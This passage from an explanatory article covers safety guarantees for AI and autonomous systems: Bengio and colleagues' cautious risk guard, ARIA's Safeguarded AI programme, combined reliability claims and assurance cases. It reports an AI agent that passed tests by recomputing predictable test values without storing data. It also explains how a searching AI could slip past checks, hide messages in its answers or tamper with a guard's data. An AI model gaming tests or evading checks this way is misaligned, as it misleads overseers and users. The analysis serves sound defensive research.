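| Wet | 25% | 2% |
| Icy | 5% | 60% |

With α = 0.1, the guard drops the icy theory, because 5% is less than a tenth of 100%, and estimates the risk at 2%. With α = 0.04, it keeps all three theories and estimates the risk at 60%. A weighted average of the predictions would give 3.6%. If C is 5%, only the guard with α = 0.04 stops the car from accelerating.

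Bengio and colleagues prove that if α < δp, where p is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true risk, for any action at any time. Unlucky data can lower the true theory's probability for a while, but the chance that it ever falls below δp is at most δ. As long as it stays at δp or above, it exceeds α, so the guard keeps the true theory and the estimate is at least as high as the risk that theory predicts.

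The theorem requires p to be greater than zero, so the true theory must be among the candidates. If the road is covered in oil and no theory allows for that, all three may underestimate the danger. More data won't necessarily help, because the guard may settle on the theory that best predicts ordinary driving, even if that theory is wrong about rare skids.

A very small p is also a problem. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below about 1 in 20,000. A realistic set of theories about the world would be far larger. The guard would then have to keep so many improbable theories that at least one would probably predict disaster for almost any action.

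The experiment in the paper shows this effect with 1,024 theories. A simulated agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, without knowing which of ten features earned a reward. Any reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the most profitable options were also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each guard:

- With α close to 0, the guard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little.
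- With α close to 1, the guard rejected few actions and the agent often died. It usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.
- With α in between, the guard did about as well as one that simply averaged the theories' predictions.

In this experiment the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds 1/1,024. The guard was therefore either too cautious to be useful or not clearly better than an average. The limit C also applies to each action separately. With 25 chances to explode in each episode, even a guard that uses the true theory and allows a 10% risk each time could let the agent die in 93% of episodes.

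A guard that rejects everything still meets a safety specification. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, therefore adds a list of behaviours that the system must be able to carry out:

required behaviours ⊆ possible behaviours ⊆ permitted behaviours.

Gopinath also proves in Lean that a hierarchy of components, such as a supervised team of AI agents, refines its overall specification if every component meets its own obligations. Nobody has yet proved that this model matches a real team of agents and the effects of its actions on the outside world.

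### An AI that searches for the model's mistakes

Optimisation pushes a system towards the limits of what its model permits, where an error in the model does the most harm. A cautious driver may never be harmed by the model's wrong figure for the car's brakes. At 20 m/s on a wet road, the car needs 53.0 m before it can safely accelerate, so a driver who always leaves 60 m is safe. A program that minimises travel time accelerates at 36.0 m, the least that the model permits, and crashes.

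Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that had to speed up a program that stores data. The new version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the data. The test values were predictable, so the program recalculated them whenever the benchmark read them. A formal proof would not have caught this, because the requirements didn't include storing whatever data the program receives, and the model of the environment contained only predictable values.

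Searching also makes measured error rates misleading. Suppose a check wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. If an AI proposes a single harmful action by accident, the check will almost certainly stop it. But if the AI tries 30,000 different harmful actions, and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 95%. The ε in (1 − ε)ⁿ can mislead in a similar way, because engineers might measure it while the AI behaves normally, and the AI might later favour the actions for which the model is wrong.

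If the model is sound and the proof and specification are also right, no harmful action will pass the check, however long the AI searches. So for an AI that searches hard, a model that is right 99.99% of the time may be far less safe than a cruder one that is sound.

Engineers can also give the AI less to choose from. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that a solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, so it can't hide a message in its answer or pick a harmful variant. Most design problems have many acceptable solutions, though. Engineers could ask for the cheapest one, but the AI would then have to prove that nothing cheaper exists. Ammann's weaker alternative is to limit how much information the choice can carry, although an AI that chooses freely among 1,024 approved designs can still convey ten bits.

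The AI might also interfere with the guard's data. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that an action causes harm with the theory that it causes a record of harm. Both fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records. A guard with a small enough α keeps both theories, and it can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harmful. But the guard will probably have to estimate these probabilities with neural networks, and the researchers don't yet know how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the networks' errors.

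### What ARIA's programme has changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, says the original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

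In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

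ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that companies had made high-risk AI openly available, although ARIA had thought they might not. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

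ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove the security of real software and hardware. Their targets include systems that contain AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals, summarised in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), also offered £2–3 million for a team to attack the results with AI tools. Such attacks can reveal assumptions that the proofs' authors missed.

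Work outside cybersecurity is at an earlier stage. In April 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced a project to calculate quantitative guarantees for AI that analyses business processes. The start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and begun working with companies on applications. ARIA's page lists no AI system that already controls a physical process under a guarantee of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues described.

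Ammann cites a demonstration from about a decade ago by HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Verified software components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. This is good evidence for proofs about software, but it didn't test whether anyone can build a sound model of the world in which an AI acts. ARIA's change of direction doesn't show that such a model is impossible, since ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason, not a failure of the physical models. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

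## Combining proof, tests and monitoring into one claim

Proofs, tests and monitors produce separate results, but a buyer or regulator needs one claim about the whole car. Suppose the car's engineers have proved that it stops in time under three assumptions: the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², the distance sensor overstates the distance by at most 0.5 m, and the controller decides at least every 0.1 s. Test journeys have given them an upper limit, at 98.3% confidence, on how often each assumption fails: 1% of journeys for the brakes and 0.1% each for the sensor and the timing.

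A journey can be unsafe only if at least one assumption fails, and the chance of that is at most 1% + 0.1% + 0.1% = 1.2%. Each of these three limits comes from a procedure that gives a wrong limit in at most 1.7% of test series, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most about 5%. The engineers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 1.2% of journeys are unsafe.

Neither addition requires independence. If a cold night weakens the brakes and confuses the sensor on the same journey, the sum counts that journey twice, which only makes the limit too high. The engineers can take all three limits from the same journeys. The higher confidence level requires more testing, since a limit of 1% now takes about 410 journeys without a failure instead of 300.

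The 1.2% leaves out the possibility that the proof is wrong or the list of assumptions is incomplete. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, explains that a unit supplying the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, while its restart procedure assumed at most one. If the car's engineers see a 2% chance of such a flaw in their argument, and don't know what the car would do then, they have to assume it would fail. The limit rises to 3.2%, and further brake tests won't reduce the extra 2%.

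A weaker claim that doesn't depend on the proof can reduce the risk the flaw adds. Thirty complete journeys without a collision support a limit of about 10%, so the flaw adds only 2% of 10%, or 0.2%, for a total of 1.4%. Strigini (2025) made this point in a workshop talk and added that such a backup claim limits the risk mainly in early operation.

Overlap matters more when engineers treat one piece of evidence as confirming another. If an AI agent writes both a program and its tests, a single misreading of the specification can make both wrong in the same way, so the tests pass. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three programs. A second AI verifier that started without the original agent's context detected more of them than that agent's tests did. Using a model from another company did not improve detection further.

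### A simple second channel

Adding up risks can only increase the total, whereas a backup should reduce it. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, calculate how much a backup reduces the risk. The problem arose at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. It was required to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

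If two systems each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, they can fail together more often than 1 in a million, the product of their rates, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each then fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall. Even if the two fail independently on hard demands, they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of all demands, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than 1 in a million.

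Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by asking a different question about the simple channel. They call it perfect if no demand will ever make it fail, and they use the probability that it is imperfect. The whole system can fail only if the complex channel fails on this demand and the simple channel is imperfect. The simple channel is either perfect or not, whichever demand arrives, so a demand that is hard for the complex channel doesn't make the simple one more likely to be imperfect. Multiplying is therefore valid:

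chance that the system fails on a demand ≤ (failure rate of the complex channel) × (chance that the simple channel is imperfect).

If the two probabilities are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the limit is 1 in 100,000. The limit is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.

A proof supports a low estimate of the chance that a program is imperfect, but even a program with a valid proof can be imperfect if its specification is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby considered chances of imperfection from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible, though they acknowledged that nobody had experience of assessing them.

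The argument also treats both numbers as known. In practice, if the complex channel fails a test, assessors may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements at all, and so trust the simple channel less too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate probability C, and assume that the system certainly fails if one of them is justified. The limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

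where P_A is the failure rate of the complex channel and P_B the chance that the simple one is imperfect, both leaving aside the shared doubts. If C is 1 in 100,000, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 reduces the product to 1 in 100 million, but the total stays just above 1 in 100,000. From then on, the engineers gain more by checking the shared requirements than by verifying either channel further.

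The same reasoning applies to a monitor that watches a complicated controller. If the controller makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, undetected dangerous decisions occur at most about once in a million hours. The engineers must add to this the rate of failures from anything the two share, such as a sensor. The total still excludes failures like the one on the wet road, where the monitor detects the problem but the fallback can't stop the car in time.

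A monitor can also cause harm while working as designed. In May 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. A proof that the monitor followed its rule would not have helped, because the rule was wrong.

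### Updating a proof with experience

A proof makes it more likely that a program has no dangerous faults, and every year without a failure makes it more likely still. Bayesian inference combines the two by starting from a prior probability, based on the proof and other evidence about development, and updating it with the operating record. But the result also depends on how often the program would fail if it did have a fault, which nobody knows. Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever failure rate gives the worst prediction.

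Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a safety system in a fleet of cars, with a 50% prior probability of having no dangerous fault. The fleet then drives for a year without a failure. A fault that almost always causes a failure within a year would have shown up, and one that almost never causes a failure matters little. The worst case is a fault between these extremes, with about a 59% chance of causing a failure in a year.

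In that case, the chance that the system had a fault but ran for the year without failing is 50% × 41%, or about 21%. The chance that it had no fault is 50%. After a year without failure, the probability of a fault is 21/71, or about 29%, and the chance of a failure in the next year is 29% × 59%, or about 17%. The worst-case chance of another year without failure is therefore 83%. If the prior probability of no fault is 90% instead of 50%, it is 97%.

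The prediction gets weaker the further ahead it looks, and eventually falls back to the prior. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, therefore describe starting with a few aircraft for a few months and using their record to justify wider use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have since formalised this approach for self-driving vehicles as "confidence bootstrapping".

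Once the software causes a single failure, the probability that it is fault-free falls to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because people already react this way when a supposedly faultless product fails.

A real vehicle always has some chance of an accident, for example because a tyre can burst. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore use a prior about a low accident rate. They calculate how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A standard test without a prior requires 275 million miles. Assessors who are already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people need 69 million miles, while those who are only 10% confident need 476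 million.

We can check the 69 million miles by hand. A 90% prior means odds of 9 to 1 that the cars are safe, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. In the worst case, unsafe cars are barely worse than human drivers, which makes them the hardest to detect. Such cars have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, while safe cars almost certainly will. Driving that far without a fatality therefore raises the odds to 9 to 0.47, or about 19 to 1.

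Only part of this evidence carries over to a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessors are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it must drive another 19 million miles without a fatality. If they are only 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the 90% prior applied only to the old version.

The prior must come from evidence other than the miles later used to update it. If the engineers raise it to 90% because the test fleet drove well, and then update it with the same fleet's miles, they count those miles twice. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, with similar proofs, turned out to have no dangerous faults, but few organisations have such records. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in or around all three of the verified systems they studied, which is evidence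 against a high prior for a complete system just because its core has a proof.

### Combining the readings of several monitors

Those methods give one figure for a design or a fleet. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) instead estimate the probability that a proof applies to a system at a given moment. Each of their monitors outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that one assumption holds. The researchers first calibrate each monitor on recorded runs, aiming for the assumption to hold about 80% of the time when the monitor outputs 0.8.

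Suppose a proof needs two assumptions, and their monitors output 0.9 and 0.3. Multiplying gives 0.27, which is right if the assumptions hold or fail independently. A more cautious rule squares the product, giving 0.07. An average with equal weights gives 0.6, which is too high, because the chance that both assumptions hold can't exceed the chance that the second one does. Two other rules, logistic regression and a Bayesian estimate, use runs in which the researchers recorded both monitors together to learn how to combine the readings.

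They tested these rules on two simulated systems. One was the mountain car, which had to reach the top of its hill within 110 steps. In some runs, the hill was steeper than in the model. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, with a one-in-three chance that a fin would jam.

The table shows how well each rule predicted safety. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average difference between the confidence and how often the system was safe.

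| Rule | Mountain car: ranking | Mountain car: error | Underwater vehicle: ranking | Underwater vehicle: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor that ranks better alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Squared product | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

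Combining the monitors improved the ranking in every case. The product did well without any joint data, so different teams could build and calibrate their monitors separately. Ruchkin and colleagues prove bounds on the product's calibration error, but only for the case of two assumptions and under conditions that include a form of independence.

The average error doesn't show how overconfident the product could be. In both systems, the product's confidence was at worst about 18 percentage points higher than the actual frequency of safety. Recalibrating the monitors to penalise overconfidence removed the problem for the underwater vehicle but not for the mountain car, where readings above 90% became less cautious. The researchers suggest using such monitors as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety. Engineers therefore shouldn't assume in a safety claim that a reading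 of 95% means 95% of such moments are safe.

### Assurance cases

Engineers cannot sensibly put a number on every doubt, so they also need a way to present the whole argument for others to challenge. An assurance case does this with a main claim, the evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. According to Rushby, traditional certification prescribes the evidence and leaves the claims and the argument largely implicit.

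Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires every step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. A proof serves as evidence for a single claim, such as "the source code satisfies the specification", and separate claims cover why the proof tool can be trusted. The conditions that make a step valid go into a side-claim. If the engineers argue that the car is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list, the side-claim is that the list is complete.

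Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are doubts that could overturn the argument. One for the car might be "all the test stops used new tyres". The engineers can answer it by testing worn tyres, or narrow the claim to cars whose tyres have a minimum tread. They can also accept it as a residual doubt if they show that the risk is negligible. The goal is an indefeasible case, in which the reviewers have considered every credible objection and are confident that no remaining one would change the decision. Reviewers can therefore treat an incomplete list of assumptions as a defeater, although nobody can prove that they thought of everything.

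Developers tend to overlook flaws in their own systems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) therefore recommends giving challengers inside and outside the company the explicit goal of finding mistakes in the reasoning.

Calculating one confidence figure for a whole case is difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidence in all the supporting claims or, more cautiously, add up the doubts. With 100 claims at 99% each, multiplying gives 37% confidence and adding up the doubts gives zero. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either method for general use, because the results are very low and hardly depend on how the argument fits together. For instance, two different kinds of evidence for the same claim should raise confidence in it. Their newer method uses different formulas for different kinds of step,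 and applies them only after the argument has passed the logical review. Sion and April avoid a total score and list what has and hasn't been verified for each requirement.

### Two aviation standards

DO-178C is the main guideline for certifying software in airliners. Its supplement DO-333 allows formal proofs to replace some reviews and tests. Applicants must justify that their method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and must describe and justify every assumption. If the proof is about a model or source code, they must also show that the property still holds for the compiled program. Some tests on the actual computer are still required. These requirements cover the path from specification to machine code well, but Rushby points out that DO-178B, the guideline's predecessor, was meant to show that software matches its requirements, not that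 the aircraft is safe.

ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance, covers aircraft functions too complex to certify in the usual way. It puts them in an arrangement like the Simplex architecture, where the strictest checks apply to the simpler monitor, switch and fallback. Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar trade-off in the aircraft guideline ARP4754, which allows the main channel to meet a lower assurance level if the monitor is built to the highest one.

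### Comparing the methods

| Method | Gap it addresses | Runs it covers | What it assumes | What forces engineers to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement proof | Between model and source code | All runs | The specification and the definition of the programming language are right | A change to the code or specification |
| Verified compiler | Between source and compiled code | All runs without undefined behaviour | The compiler's models of the language and processor are right | A new compiler or type of processor |
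| Proof about the binary | Between specification and machine code | All runs the machine model allows | The models of the processor and operating system are right | Any change to the binary |
| Verification with machine arithmetic | Between exact and rounded numbers | All inputs in the stated range | The number format and order of operations are known, or a bound covers them | A new processor, library or network |
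| Conformance testing | Between model and running program | The recorded runs | The logs are accurate and detailed enough | A change to the code or model |
| Wider environment model | Between model and surroundings | All behaviour within the ranges | Reality stays within the ranges, and no effect is missing | New equipment or operating conditions |
| Monitor with fallback | Assumptions that fail during use | The current run, up to the latest measurement | The sensors are right, and the fallback acts in time | A change to the model, sensors or fallback |
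| Measured failure rates | Unknown frequency of failed assumptions | Future runs like the sampled ones | The sample represents future use | Wear, new conditions or a new version |
| Possibly perfect second channel | Faults left in a complex program | A random demand in normal use | Someone has counted the shared doubts separately | A change to either channel, or one failure of the simple one |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | Faults left after a proof | Future operation like the past | The prior is justified and independent of the operating record | A new version, new conditions or an unexpected failure |
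| Assurance case | Missing links between pieces of evidence | Those the evidence covers | Reviewers have found the important objections | Any change that reopens an objection |

If the manufacturer fits cheaper tyres, the proofs about the code and the binary remain valid, as do the limits for the sensor and the timing. The 1% limit for the brakes does not, so the engineers can't claim 1.2% for the whole car until they have measured the brakes again. After a software update, the brake measurements still count, but the engineers have to repeat the refinement proof and measure the timing again.
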